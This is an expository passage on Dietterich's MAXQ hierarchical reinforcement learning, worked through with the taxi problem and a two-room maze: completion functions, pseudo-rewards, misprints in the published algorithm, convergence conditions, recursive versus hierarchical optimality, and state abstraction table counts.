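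With the split, a reward passes back through fewer table entries to reach the start of a trip. Suppose again that all entries start at 0, that $\alpha$ is one half and $\gamma$ is 1, and that the taxi repeats the same ten-action trip from $s_1$. Flat Q-learning carries the delivery reward back one action per trip, so the first move's entry doesn't reflect the delivery until the tenth trip. With MAXQ-0, the first trip raises the value of Putdown at Blue to 9.5. On the second trip, the completion value for Put after Navigate(Blue) rises to 4.75. On the third, the completion value for Root after Get rises to about 2.4, so the value of $s_1$ already reflects the delivery. MAXQ-0 still isn't faster overall, because without state abstraction it has more table entries to fill than a flat learner.

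The hierarchy can be used without storing the value function in parts. Dietterich's slides, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simpler method that applies Q-learning to each subtask's SMDP and stores $Q(i,s,a)$ as one number. This method also converges, and it needs no search. But each parent's table then includes its own copy of the child's value. If the taxi discovers a shorter route to Red, the simpler method has to relearn the entries for both Get and Put through further trips. In MAXQ, both parents' Q values improve at once because the program recomputes them from the shared value of Navigate(Red).

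### Learning from every state along the way

When a seven-move drive to Blue ends, MAXQ-0 updates Put's completion value for only one state, the one in which the drive began. A technique called all-states updating uses the other six states as well. Suppose that child $a$ passes through states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and ends in $s'$. For each $j$ from 1 to $N$, the program performs

$$C(i,s_j,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,C(i,s_j,a) + \alpha\,\gamma^{N+1-j}\,\max_{a'} Q(i,s',a')$$

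The exponent is the number of steps from $s_j$ to the end of the child. To allow these updates, each call returns a list of the states it visited instead of a step count, and each parent joins its children's lists and passes the result up. Dietterich used all-states updating in all the experiments that accompany the algorithm.

In the preprint, he justifies it by arguing that if $a$ was the best choice in the first state, it should also be the best choice in the later ones. That is irrelevant, because a completion value has to be accurate for every child, including bad choices. In the journal version, *MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, 2000), he argues instead that the child would have reached the same final state if it had started from any of the later states, because its policy depends only on the current state.

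That is right for Navigate, whose children are all primitive actions. It may not hold for a child with subtasks of its own, because what such a child does next can also depend on the stack. The half-learned taxi from the previous section is already heading for Green when it reaches the middle row, so it takes longer to finish Get than a taxi that starts Get on the same square and heads straight for Red. With discounting, an update based on the first taxi's trip is slightly wrong for the second. This error disappears if the state determines the stack, as it does for a well-trained taxi.

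Kaelbling's earlier all-goals updating goes further by applying one experience to several subtasks. A single move north is informative about driving to each of the four landmarks, so the program can use it to update all four versions of Navigate. This is easy for primitive actions, which behave the same way whichever subtask calls them. For higher-level children, the program would have to identify which parents could have called them and with which parameters. Dietterich sketched a way to do this but did not implement it because of that complexity.

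### Keeping pseudo-rewards out of the parents' values

MAXQ-0 cannot discourage a subtask from ending badly. Dietterich gives the example of a taxi world in which hitting a wall ends the episode with a reward of −5. If the target is more than five moves away, the best policy for Navigate is to crash into a wall. A pseudo-reward of −100 for any ending away from the target would prevent this. The obvious way to include it is to add it to the reward in the update.

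But the penalty then enters the subtask's value, which its parent receives as a reward. Suppose a robot can take a short, slippery hallway or a longer, safe one. The short one takes five steps, but one time in ten the robot slips out at the side and needs two more steps to recover. The long one takes eight steps. The short hallway is better, with an average value of −5.2 against −8. But if the program adds a penalty of 100 for slipping out, the short hallway's average falls to −15.2 and the parent learns to avoid it. The designer picked 100 only because it was large enough to steer the subtask toward its goal, and it has nothing to do with the two extra steps that a slip actually adds. The error spreads to every level above, so the program solves a different problem from the one it was given.

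The full algorithm, MAXQ-Q, avoids this by keeping two completion functions for each subtask. The private one, $\tilde{C}$, includes the pseudo-reward, and the program uses it only to choose among the subtask's children. The public one, $C$, contains only real reward, and the program uses it to compute the value that it passes up to the parent. After child $a$ ends in $s'$, the program first finds the best next child by the private standard:

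$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'}\,[\tilde{C}(i,s',a') + V(a',s')]$$

It then updates both functions on the assumption that $a^*$ comes next:

$$\tilde{C}(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{C}(i,s,a) + \alpha\,\gamma^N[\tilde{R}_i(s') + \tilde{C}(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')]$$

$$C(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,C(i,s,a) + \alpha\,\gamma^N[C(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')]$$

If the subtask ends in $s'$, no child comes next, and only the pseudo-reward $\tilde{R}_i(s')$ remains inside the brackets. The first update is a form of Q-learning. The second resembles SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the action the agent has chosen next, even if another action has a higher value. The second update uses $a^*$, even though another child may be better by real reward alone, because the subtask will call $a^*$ and the parent needs an accurate estimate of the real reward the subtask will earn.

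In the two-room maze from the previous section, a robot that has just come through the upper door is two moves from the goal. With the corrected goal predicate and a penalty of 100, the private value of stepping back out is −101 and that of walking to the goal is −2. The robot therefore walks to the goal, and the program passes −2 up to Root. If the robot slipped and went back through the door, Root's values would include the negative rewards for that step and for returning, but not the penalty of 100.

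### Errors in the printed algorithm

Anyone implementing MAXQ-Q from the published listing should correct three errors. The most visible is in line 16 of the preprint's table, the update for $\tilde{C}$, which has $V(a^*,s)$ where the equation above has $V(a^*,s')$. The next line, for $C$, correctly has $s'$. The journal version moves the $\tilde{C}$ update to line 15 but repeats the mistake. It must be a misprint, because $a^*$ is the child to call after $a$ has ended, and by then the agent is in $s'$. Dietterich's original 1998 equations use $s'$ in both updates. (They also contain an extra reward term, because that version lets the designer divide the rewards among the subtasks.)

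In the taxi problem, after Get calls Navigate(Red) from $s_1$ and the taxi arrives, the best next child is Pickup, which is worth −1 at Red. Pickup is illegal in $s_1$ and worth −10 there, so a program that follows the misprinted line learns a private completion value of −10 instead of −1.

The second error is in the preprint's all-states updating. The list of visited states starts with the most recent, but the algorithm gives that state the largest number of steps and counts down. On a seven-move drive with $\gamma = 0.9$, the square next to Blue would wrongly get a discount factor of 0.48 and the square where the drive began would get 0.9, when the two should be swapped. *MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* corrects this by counting up from 1. The order makes no difference without discounting.

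The third is in the search that computes a subtask's value, and it appears in both versions. The routine picks the child with the highest sum of $V$ and $C$, but the printed line returns only the child's $V$. Taken literally, this would drop every completion term and give Root a value of −1 in $s_1$, the value of the move north. The surrounding equations show that the routine should return the sum.

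### When the values converge

The representation theorem assumed a fixed policy. During learning, every subtask's policy is changing, so each parent is trying to learn an SMDP whose rewards and transition probabilities keep shifting. Dietterich proves that MAXQ-0 nevertheless converges with probability 1 to a unique recursively optimal policy, one in which each subtask does as well as it can given its children's policies. This may still fall short of the best policy that the graph allows. The theorem has these conditions:

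- Either rewards are discounted, or the task is episodic and every deterministic policy has some chance of finishing from every state.
- Immediate rewards are bounded. (The preprint had to assume instead that the learned values stay bounded.)
- Each subtask's learning rates are positive and satisfy the same conditions as in Q-learning.
- Each subtask's exploration policy keeps trying every child in every state that it keeps visiting, but becomes greedy in the limit, which means that it ends up always choosing the child with the highest Q value.
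- Each subtask breaks ties between equally good children by a fixed order.

The taxi problem fails the first condition when $\gamma = 1$, because a taxi that always drives north never finishes. The theorem does apply with a discount factor slightly below 1.

The exploration requirement is stricter than in flat Q-learning, where the program can keep choosing at random forever and still learn the right values. MAXQ learns a parent task's values from where its child task ends and how long the child takes, so if the child kept making random moves, the parent's values would reflect them. Dietterich's slides give two suitable policies. One chooses at random with a probability $\epsilon$ that gradually shrinks to zero. The other is Boltzmann exploration, which uses the same formula as the Boltzmann-rational agent, with $\beta$ growing without limit.

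Fixed tie-breaking is necessary because two endings can be equally good for a subtask but have very different values for its parent. Suppose a robot in the left-hand room of the maze is equally far from both doors. Either door is an optimal way to finish Exit, but the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. If Exit's policy kept switching between them, the completion values for Root would never settle. Dietterich's 1998 proof assumed that all of a subtask's optimal policies lead to the same endings with the same probabilities, which rules out mazes like this one. The fixed order removes that restriction by making the final policy unique. But the order is arbitrary, so the final policy may use the lower door, even though it is farther from the goal.

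The proof works upwards from the primitive actions. For a primitive action, the update keeps a running average of the rewards received, which converges to the expected reward under the learning-rate conditions.

Now take a subtask $i$ and assume that its children's values and behaviour are converging. Let $V^*$ and $P^*$ be the limits of the children's values and transition probabilities. If the children had already reached those limits, the ideal update would replace a table of completion values $C$ with

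$$(UC)(i,s,a) = \sum_{s',N} P^*(s',N|s,a)\,\gamma^N \max_{a'}\,[C(i,s',a') + V^*(a',s')]$$

The real update differs from this because it uses a single observed outcome instead of an average over all possible outcomes, which adds zero-mean noise that averages out as the learning rates shrink. It also uses the children's current values and behaviour instead of their limits. This adds a systematic error, which goes to zero because the children are converging. The proof needs greedy exploration and fixed tie-breaking for this step.

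It remains to show that the ideal update moves any table closer to the correct one, $C^*$. Dietterich borrows this from Q-learning. The corresponding update for Q values, $T$, is known to shrink the distance to $Q^*$ by at least some factor $\beta$ below 1, measured as the largest weighted difference between entries. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the Boltzmann parameter.) Once the children have settled, $Q = V^* + C$ and $TQ = V^* + UC$, so

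$$\|(V^* + UC) - (V^* + C^*)\| \le \beta\,\|(V^* + C) - (V^* + C^*)\|$$

The $V^*$ terms cancel, which leaves the same guarantee for $C$. A standard theorem on noisy updates then shows that $C$ converges to $C^*$. The value and behaviour of subtask $i$ therefore settle, so the argument can be repeated for its parents, and so on up to Root. One intermediate line of the printed proof wrongly discounts the child's reward by $\gamma^N$, but the next line correctly drops the factor, and the argument is unaffected.

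The subtasks can all learn at the same time, even though the proof proceeds level by level. Root and Get can start learning before Navigate has learned to avoid walls, because the learning rates have an infinite sum, so later experience can outweigh any finite stretch of bad early estimates. Dietterich considers simultaneous learning the notable feature of the algorithm, since the designer doesn't need to train the subtasks one at a time or decide when each is good enough. The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes.

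The full proof covers MAXQ-0 without all-states updating. Dietterich states the same result for MAXQ-Q as a corollary and describes the argument as identical but more tedious. The proof for $\tilde{C}$ follows the MAXQ-0 proof and relies on a similar proof that the public values $C$ converge.

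## Recursive, hierarchical and global optimality

MAXQ-Q converges to a recursively optimal policy. The task graph may permit a better policy than that, and a learner without a task graph may find a better one still. "Optimal" therefore has three meanings:

- A globally optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy for the MDP, with or without subtasks.
- A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy that the task graph permits.
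- In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy earns the most reward and pseudo-reward within that subtask, given its children's policies. Rewards that arrive after the subtask ends don't count.

In the ordinary taxi problem, recursively optimal, hierarchically optimal and globally optimal policies all achieve the same reward. Each drive ends at a single location that the taxi has to reach anyway, so completing each part as fast as possible also completes the whole task as fast as possible.

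If the passenger can change destination during the trip, however, even the hierarchically optimal policy is not globally optimal. In one of Dietterich's experiments, moves sometimes go astray, and the passenger switches destination with probability 0.3 once the taxi has moved one square from the pickup. Suppose the taxi has left Red for Blue and is one square south of Red when the passenger decides on Yellow, three moves away. Navigate(Blue) is on the stack and ends only at Blue, so even if no move goes astray, the taxi drives six more moves to Blue and then seven to Yellow. No policy that the graph permits can turn the taxi round sooner.

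### The nearer door

The two-room maze separates recursive from hierarchical optimality. Root has to call Exit first and then GotoGoal, at a reward of −1 per move. Take a robot in the left-hand room that is slightly closer to the lower door:

| | Lower door | Upper door |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to get through the door | 3 | 5 |
| Moves from there to the goal | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

If both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0, the best policy for Exit is to leave by the shortest way, so the robot takes the lower door and needs nine moves. The graph permits the seven-move route, and MAXQ's stored values can represent it, but a policy that takes it is not optimal for Exit. Here the hierarchically optimal policy is also globally optimal.

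Dietterich says that nobody had noticed this problem before because earlier work used subtasks with a single terminal state. It is still easy to miss. *Hi-Agent* (2025), which describes a system that operates mobile devices with one policy to set subgoals and another to carry them out, claims to prove that a recursively optimal policy is globally optimal whenever the optimal sequence of actions splits into valid subtasks. The maze is a counterexample, because its optimal seven-move route splits into Exit and GotoGoal but the recursively optimal policy takes nine moves. The proof relies on the upper policy choosing the best subgoal, which isn't enough if several states satisfy that subgoal and the one the lower policy reaches affects later rewards.

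### Repairing the pseudo-rewards

Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower door fixes the problem in the maze. For the robot described in the table, leaving by the lower door then scores −3 − 6 = −9 within Exit, and leaving by the upper door scores −5 − 2 = −7. The best policy for Exit is now also the best for the whole task.

But −2 and −6 are the optimal values of the two squares just beyond the doors. To choose them, the designer has to solve the right-hand room before the program starts learning. In a larger problem, the designer would have to know the optimal value of every state where a subtask can end.

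*Decomposition Techniques for Planning in Stochastic Domains* (Dean and Lin, 1995) divides a planning problem into regions and treats each as a small MDP. As Dietterich describes it, their iterative method starts with a guessed value for each state where a subtask can end. It finds the best policy for each subtask under those guesses, then finds the best policy for the parent with the subtasks' policies held fixed. This gives new values for the end states, which replace the guesses, and the process repeats.

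In the maze, if the program guesses 0 for both doors, the robot takes the lower door on the first pass. The program also finds the true values, −2 and −6, on that pass, so it chooses the correct door on the second. More passes are necessary when the value of an ending depends on how the robot will carry out other subtasks whose policies are still changing. Dean and Lin proved that the process converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. (Dietterich writes "recursively" at one point, which must be a slip, because the first pass already produces a recursively optimal policy for its guesses.) The program solves the whole hierarchical problem again on each pass, which isn't always faster than solving the flat problem once. The proof also requires every subtask to use the full state.

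Ronald Parr proposed computing several policies for each subtask in advance, under different pseudo-rewards chosen to bring the results as close as desired to hierarchical optimality. This requires solving a series of linear programs, which take more computation as the subtask's number of states grows. A designer can do something similar by hand when the subtask can end in only a few ways. With one copy of Exit for each door, Root chooses between the copies using values that include the trip to the goal, and it can learn that the upper copy is worth −7 and the lower copy −9.

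Dietterich also sketched a way to adjust pseudo-rewards during learning. Whenever subtask $j$ ends in state $s'$ and returns control to its parent $i$, the program would move the pseudo-reward towards the parent's value for that state:

$$\tilde{R}_j(s') \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{R}_j(s') + \alpha\,\tilde{V}(i,s')$$

If the subtask ignores part of the state, the pseudo-reward settles at an average. Suppose the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower in half of all episodes, and the distances are reversed in the rest. If Exit ignores the goal's location, both doors average −4 and the robot goes back to using the door nearer to it, which is the best it can do without knowing where the goal is. Dietterich expected such an algorithm to find the best policy consistent with what each subtask ignores, but gave no proof. A subtask with two parents would also receive two sets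 of values, which may conflict.

### The case for the weaker standard

Dietterich accepts recursive optimality deliberately. His argument has four steps:

1. A fixed termination predicate and pseudo-reward define a problem that the program can solve without knowing which parent will call the subtask.
2. Every parent can then use the same solution, and the subtask can ignore any part of the state that matters only to its parents.
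3. A hierarchically optimal subtask has to allow for what happens after it ends. It therefore needs every part of the state that affects the value of its endings, which in general means the entire state.
4. Sharing subtasks and ignoring parts of the state speed up learning so much that they are worth some loss of reward.

The maze illustrates the first three steps. Suppose the left-hand room has 20 squares, the robot has three moves, and the goal may be on any of 20 squares in the right-hand room. If Exit means only "leave by the shortest route", its table needs 20 x 3 = 60 completion values, which remain correct wherever the goal is. If Exit has to choose the door that suits the goal, the table needs 60 values for each of the 20 goal positions, or 1,200 in total.

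The fourth step is a judgement about typical problems, and Dietterich concedes that recursively optimal policies may be much worse than hierarchically optimal ones. In the maze, taking the nearer door adds at most four moves. If the lower door led into a long detour, the loss could be as large as the detour, and Exit's own rewards would not reflect it.

*Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026), a theoretical paper, still uses a target close to what Dietterich called recursive optimality. It compares the learner with the best way of choosing among subproblem policies that are each optimal for their own subproblem. The paper notes that this target usually differs from the optimum of the flat problem.

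### Counting the reward after a subtask ends

In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002), at Berkeley, let a designer write an incomplete program in ALisp, a version of the language Lisp that leaves some choices to be learned. They report that subtasks can ignore much of the state while the whole program remains hierarchically optimal. On two variants of the taxi problem, their method learned better policies faster and transferred learned skills from one problem to another.

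ALisp splits the value of a choice into three parts:

$$Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e$$

The first two terms, the child's own value and the completion function, come from MAXQ. The new term, $Q_e$, is all the reward after the current subtask ends. For the robot in the table, a first move towards the lower door is worth −1 − 2 − 6 = −9, and a first move towards the upper door is worth −1 − 4 − 2 = −7. MAXQ leaves out the last number in each sum, so it compares −3 with −5 and picks the lower door, which is worse overall.

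The difficulty is that $Q_e$ can depend on almost everything. For a taxi that serves one passenger after another, the $Q_e$ of a single move includes the fares of all future passengers. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, a paper that dates from 2006, avoid storing it. Their program learns an exit distribution $P_e(s'|s,a)$, the probability that the subtask will end in state $s'$, and computes

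$$Q_e(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P_e(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of everything still to come. The program computes it from the parent's three terms each time it calls a subtask, then uses it to make the choices inside that subtask.

Exit distributions are often very simple. Navigate(Red) always ends with the taxi at Red and everything else unchanged, whichever way the taxi turns first. $Q_e$ is therefore the same for every move, so the program loses nothing by ignoring it and the caller when choosing among them. If the taxi had a fuel gauge, however, the route would affect how much fuel remained at the end, so $Q_e$ would matter.

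Marthi and colleagues describe two more situations in which a subtask can ignore most of the state. In their version of the taxi problem, passengers differ in generosity and the taxi chooses whom to serve. Suppose heavy traffic adds a toll to each fare, and traffic changes once per trip regardless of what the taxi does. The expected tolls are then the same whichever passenger the taxi picks, so they don't affect which one it should choose. With this simplification, the program learned as quickly as it had in a world without traffic.

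If traffic instead changes at every time step, a longer trip affects the toll only by changing when the trip ends. The program can work out the value of ending at each time and place, and the subtask needs only the probabilities of those times and places. This also made learning much faster.

The method fails when the ignored variables affect later choices inside the subtask. Suppose traffic changes at every step and the taxi will soon reach a fork between a slow, safe road and a fast one beside a cliff. Whether the fast road is worth the risk depends on the traffic when the taxi gets there, so the probable arrival time depends on the traffic now. Marthi and colleagues see no exact way to keep the exit distribution small in such cases, and suggest approximations that they did not test.

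The two-room maze has the same problem if the goal moves between episodes. The best door then depends on where the goal is, and so does the probability of ending at each door, so Exit cannot ignore the goal. Dietterich's third step therefore holds for his own example but not in general. A subtask needs the caller's information only when its choices affect a variable that the caller's future reward depends on. The designer also has to identify those variables, which takes more prior knowledge than drawing a task graph.

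The experiments also give some idea of how much recursive optimality reduces performance. On a 6-by-6 grid with two waiting passengers, the recursively optimal learner performed only slightly worse than the hierarchically optimal ones. It took generous passengers to remote places too often, because it did not account for having to start the next trip from there.

### Choosing again after every action

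The program can also recover lost reward by keeping the learned values and changing how it uses them. In hierarchical greedy execution, it discards the stack after every primitive action. It then runs the same search that MAXQ-0 uses to compute Root's value, and takes the primitive action at the end of the best path. Dietterich developed this from Kaelbling's landmark method, in which the robot heads for a landmark but picks a new one as soon as it enters another landmark's region.

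When the fickle passenger changes the destination to Yellow, the search finds the path through Put and Navigate(Yellow), and the taxi changes course at once. In Dietterich's experiment, this was enough to reach globally optimal performance.

His Theorem 5 compares three values for a hierarchical policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) \le V^{hg}(0,s) \le V^{hg*}(s)$$

$V^\pi$ is the value of running $\pi$ normally. $V^{hg}$ is the sum along the best path the search finds. $V^{hg*}$ is the value of searching again after every action. The first inequality holds because the path $\pi$ would take is among those searched. Dietterich argues that the second holds because $V^{hg}$ is calculated as if the program made one greedy choice and then returned to $\pi$, whereas the program can improve on $\pi$ at every step.

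All three values may be equal even when $\pi$ is not optimal, because the search can only compare paths in the graph using values computed for $\pi$. In the maze, every path from the left-hand room goes through Exit, and Root's completion value for Exit is −6 because $\pi$ leaves by the lower door. The search adds the same −6 whichever way the robot moves first, so the robot still takes the lower door.

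Ordinary policy improvement, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, does guarantee progress. It looks one primitive action ahead and compares the values of the resulting states. Suppose the policy would leave by the upper door from the square to the north. That square is then worth −6, so moving there is worth −7, which is better than the current plan's −9. However, this method needs the transition probabilities and rewards. It also changes only one primitive action at a time, while the greedy search can switch to a different subtask near Root. The program can't repeat the improvement within the graph, because the new policy is unlikely to be hierarchical.

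The second inequality in Theorem 5 also needs a condition that Dietterich does not state. Suppose Exit's policy always uses the upper door, and the robot is one move from getting through the lower door and five from getting through the upper one. Root's completion value for Exit is now −2. Since one step finishes Exit, the search computes −1 + 0 − 2 = −3. But that step takes the robot through the lower door, six moves from the goal, so the true value is −7. If the lower door were ten moves from the goal, greedy execution would earn −11, while the original policy would earn −7. A designer who uses pseudo-rewards to steer the robot to the upper door could run into this problem, because the printed search routine adds up only the public completion values.

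Liu and Jing give two conditions under which choosing again at every step does not lower the value. First, the parent's policy must be optimal for normal execution, with the policies below it held fixed. Second, either the hierarchy must have only two levels of policies, or the parent must be able to directly call everything that its descendants can call. They construct a deeper hierarchy in which choosing again does lower the value. The taxi's graph fails the second condition, since Root cannot call Navigate, but choosing again does not lower the value there because each drive can end in only one place.

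Greedy execution also needs accurate values in states that normal execution rarely reaches. Put usually starts where the passenger got in, so the program learns little about attempting a Putdown elsewhere, and a sudden switch to greedy execution gives bad results. Using greedy execution from the start also works badly, because a parent task can learn what a child task achieves only if the child runs to its end. Dietterich therefore limits how many primitive actions the program may take before it returns to Root. In the taxi experiment, the limit began at 500 and fell by 10 after each trial until it reached 1.

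Even then, a policy learned for normal execution may not be the best one for greedy execution. Liu and Jing measure the two losses separately in a small grid with random displacements and a reward of −1 per move. The best top-level policy for running subtasks to their end earns −12 on average. The same policy earns −11 when executed greedily, choosing again at every step, but a policy optimised for greedy execution earns −8.

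They propose running each subtask to its end while gathering experience, which helps exploration, but updating the top-level values as if the agent could choose again after every action. They tested this with option-critic in a four-room maze with eight options, where a third of moves were subject to random slips. The standard agent averaged 28.9 steps to the goal when it ran each option to its end and 23.4 when it chose again at every step. An agent trained with the new updates averaged 16.8 steps.

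## State abstraction in subtasks and leaf nodes

Dietterich accepts recursive optimality largely because it allows state abstraction, which means ignoring state variables that make no difference to a subtask or a stored value. Without state abstraction, the taxi's task graph takes more memory than having no graph at all. A flat Q-learning table has 3,000 entries, whereas Dietterich counts 14,000 for MAXQ:

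| What the program stores | Entries |
|---|---|
| One-step values of the six primitive actions | 6 x 500 = 3,000 |
| Completion values in Navigate (four moves, four targets) | 4 x 4 x 500 = 8,000 |
| Completion values in Get (two children) | 2 x 500 = 1,000 |
| Completion values in Put (two children) | 2 x 500 = 1,000 |
| Completion values in Root (two children) | 2 x 500 = 1,000 |

Without state abstraction, the primitive actions alone need as many table entries as flat Q-learning. Navigate needs even more because it learns the route to Red separately for every combination of passenger location and destination, even though the route depends on neither.

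Dietterich gives five conditions under which the program can merge or drop entries without changing any value it needs. Applying all five reduces the 14,000 entries to 632.

### Max Node Irrelevance

For a subtask $i$, the designer divides the state variables (here the taxi's square, the passenger's location and the destination) into a set $X$ to keep and a set $Y$ to ignore, so that a state is a pair $s = (x, y)$. A policy is abstract if it treats any two states with the same $x$ alike.

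The variables in $Y$ are irrelevant to subtask $i$ if two things hold for every child $a$ and every stationary abstract policy $\pi$ that the subtask's descendants might follow. First, the transition probabilities split into two factors:

$$P^\pi(x',y',N|x,y,a) = P^\pi(y'|x,y,a)\; P^\pi(x',N|x,a)$$

Second, the child's value $V^\pi(a,s)$ and the pseudo-reward $\tilde{R}_i(s)$ are the same in any two states with the same $x$. In other words, the ignored variables do not affect the kept variables, how long the child takes, or any reward.

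This is safe because the kept variables then form a smaller SMDP. In the Bellman equation for the full state, the probabilities of the different $y'$ sum to 1 and drop out, which leaves the Bellman equation of the smaller SMDP. Each equation has one solution, so the values must agree, and one completion value for each $x$ is enough.

Nobody could check every possible policy, so Dietterich gives a test that needs only the components. The condition holds if $Y$ does not affect the rewards of the primitive actions below the subtask, their effects on the kept variables, or the termination predicates and pseudo-rewards of the subtask and its descendants. Navigate passes because its four moves change only the taxi's square and always give −1, and its termination predicate tests only the taxi's square. It can ignore the passenger's location and the destination, so it needs 4 x 4 x 25 = 400 entries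 instead of 8,000. Get can ignore the destination, which reduces its tables from 500 entries per child to 125. These two reductions lower the total from 14,000 entries to 5,650.

In the preprint's stricter version, $y'$ may depend on $y$ but not on $x$. This rules out the earlier example of the fickle passenger, because the taxi's square affects when the destination may change. Navigate can still safely ignore the destination, though, because it has no effect on driving. The journal version lets the ignored variables depend on the kept ones. The proof requires even less, only that the probabilities of $x'$ and $N$ are the same for every $y$.

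### Leaf Irrelevance

For a leaf node, which is a primitive action at the bottom of the task graph, the program stores only the expected one-step reward:

$$V(a,s) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,R(s'|s,a)$$

A set of variables is irrelevant to a leaf node if this sum is the same in any two states that differ only in those variables. The condition places no restriction on where the action leads, so it is weaker than the condition for subtasks. It is sufficient because a leaf node involves no choice of action, and its parent's completion function accounts for everything that happens afterwards. A subtask's completion values depend on the state where each child ends, because they measure the expected reward from that point on.

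The result of the action North depends on the taxi's square and the walls, so the Navigate subtask must keep track of the square. But North's reward is −1 in every state, so its leaf node can ignore the state entirely. The four moves therefore need four numbers instead of 2,000.

A leaf node can ignore a state variable if the action's average reward is the same for every value of that variable, even if the individual rewards differ. Suppose a move gives −1 in dry weather and either 0 or −2 with equal probability in rain. The average is −1 in both cases, so the program can ignore the weather and still learn −1, however often it rains. If every move in the rain gave −3, the stored value would depend on how much it had rained recently.

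Pickup and Putdown need two numbers each, one for legal attempts and one for illegal ones. The formal definition doesn't quite justify this, because it only allows the program to drop whole variables. Whether a Putdown is legal depends on all three variables, so the program can't drop any of them. Dietterich's count instead relies on grouping states by whether the action is legal, which is a feature computed from the variables. The reasoning behind the definition still applies, since every state in a group has the same expected reward, but the designer has to supply the test for legality.

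The six primitive actions now need 8 entries instead of 3,000. The total is 2,658, which is already below that of the flat table.

CHIRL, a method for inferring rewards with a task graph, uses "leaf node" to mean a small MDP such as Get. The agent chooses actions within such a node, so the node would have to meet the stricter condition for subtasks.

### Result Distribution Irrelevance

The next saving comes from what Dietterich calls "funnel" actions, which take the agent from many possible starting states to a few possible results. For example, Get ends with the taxi at the passenger's landmark and the passenger on board, wherever the taxi starts.

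A set of variables $Y_j$ is irrelevant to the result distribution of child $j$ if changing only those variables, say from $y_1$ to $y_2$, never changes the probability that $j$ ends in a given state after a given number of steps:

$$P^\pi(s',N|x,y_1,j) = P^\pi(s',N|x,y_2,j)$$

This condition must hold for every abstract policy $\pi$ that $j$ and its descendants might follow. Without discounting, the number of steps $N$ doesn't affect the completion value, so only the probabilities of the end states have to match. The parent's completion value for $j$ then doesn't depend on $Y_j$, because the starting state affects that value only through these probabilities.

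For a passenger going from Red to Blue, the completion value for Root after Get is 12 whichever square the taxi starts from. Root's table for Get can therefore leave out the taxi's square, which reduces it from 500 entries to 5 x 4 = 20. Navigate is also a funnel, since it always ends at its target. Get's table for Navigate shrinks from 125 entries to 5 and Put's from 500 to 20, which brings the total to 1,578.

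The taxi's square still matters to the value of Get itself, which is −2 from the square below Red and −8 from Blue. MAXQ can ignore the square in the completion value, 12, only because it stores that value separately from the value of Get. A program that stored the Q value of calling Get as a single number would need separate entries for the two squares, −2 + 12 = 10 and −8 + 12 = 4.

Funnels also depend on termination predicates. If a subtask consisted of driving five steps north, the taxi's final square would depend on where it started. Dietterich says MAXQ defines subtasks by termination predicates, despite the trouble they can cause, because state abstraction needs them.

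### Termination and Shielding

The last two conditions let the program drop entries that it can work out from the graph. The Termination condition applies when a child always completes its parent's task. Let $G_i$ be the goal predicate of subtask $i$, and suppose the pseudo-reward is zero wherever $G_i$ is true. If calling child $a$ in state $s$ can only end in states that satisfy $G_i$, then $C(i,s,a) = 0$ because nothing is left to do in subtask $i$ after $a$ finishes, and the program doesn't need to store this value.

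The child must end the parent in a terminal state that carries no pseudo-reward penalty. If the state carried a penalty of −100, the private completion value would be −100 instead of zero. Dietterich's conference paper leaves out pseudo-rewards, so its condition requires only that the parent ends.

In the taxi problem, Put always finishes with the passenger delivered, which is Root's goal. Root's completion value for Put is therefore zero in all 100 states where the passenger is in the taxi, and the total falls to 1,478.

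Shielding removes a subtask's completion values for states in which the program can never run it. It applies to subtask $i$ in state $s$ if every path from Root down to $i$ contains a subtask that is terminated in $s$ (possibly $i$ itself). The condition has to hold for every path. For example, when the passenger is in the taxi, Get is terminated, but the program can still reach Navigate through Put.

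Dietterich also applies this reasoning to a parent's entries for a terminated child. Put is terminated in the 400 states where the passenger is outside the taxi, so Root's remaining 400 entries for Put disappear. The same fact leaves Put with 100 entries for Putdown and 4 for Navigate. Get is terminated when the passenger is in the taxi, which leaves it with 100 entries for Pickup and 4 for Navigate. Root keeps 16 entries for Get, one for each pair of waiting place and destination. The full count is as follows:

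| | At first | Max Node | Leaf | Result Distribution | Termination | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | 3,000 | 3,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Get | 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 130 | 130 | 104 |
| Put | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 520 | 520 | 104 |
| Root | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 520 | 420 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 5,650 | 2,658 | 1,578 | 1,478 | 632 |

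The intermediate totals depend on the order in which the conditions are applied. Dietterich gives only the first and last totals, and attributes some of Put's savings to Max Node Irrelevance.

The 632 entries could be reduced further, to 608. Navigate(Red) terminates when the taxi is at Red, so Shielding makes its four entries for that square unnecessary. The same applies to the other three targets, for a total of 16 unnecessary entries. A legal Pickup always completes Get, and a legal Putdown always completes Put, so Termination makes another eight entries zero.

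### What the abstractions achieve and what they require

In the earlier example, the taxi is one square below Red and the state has a value of 10. That value depends on all three state variables, but none of its four terms does:

- The value of North is a constant.
- The completion value for Navigate(Red) depends on the taxi's square and the target.
- The completion value for Get depends on where the passenger is waiting.
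- The completion value for Root depends on where the passenger is waiting and the destination.

A flat table can't take advantage of this because it stores only the total.

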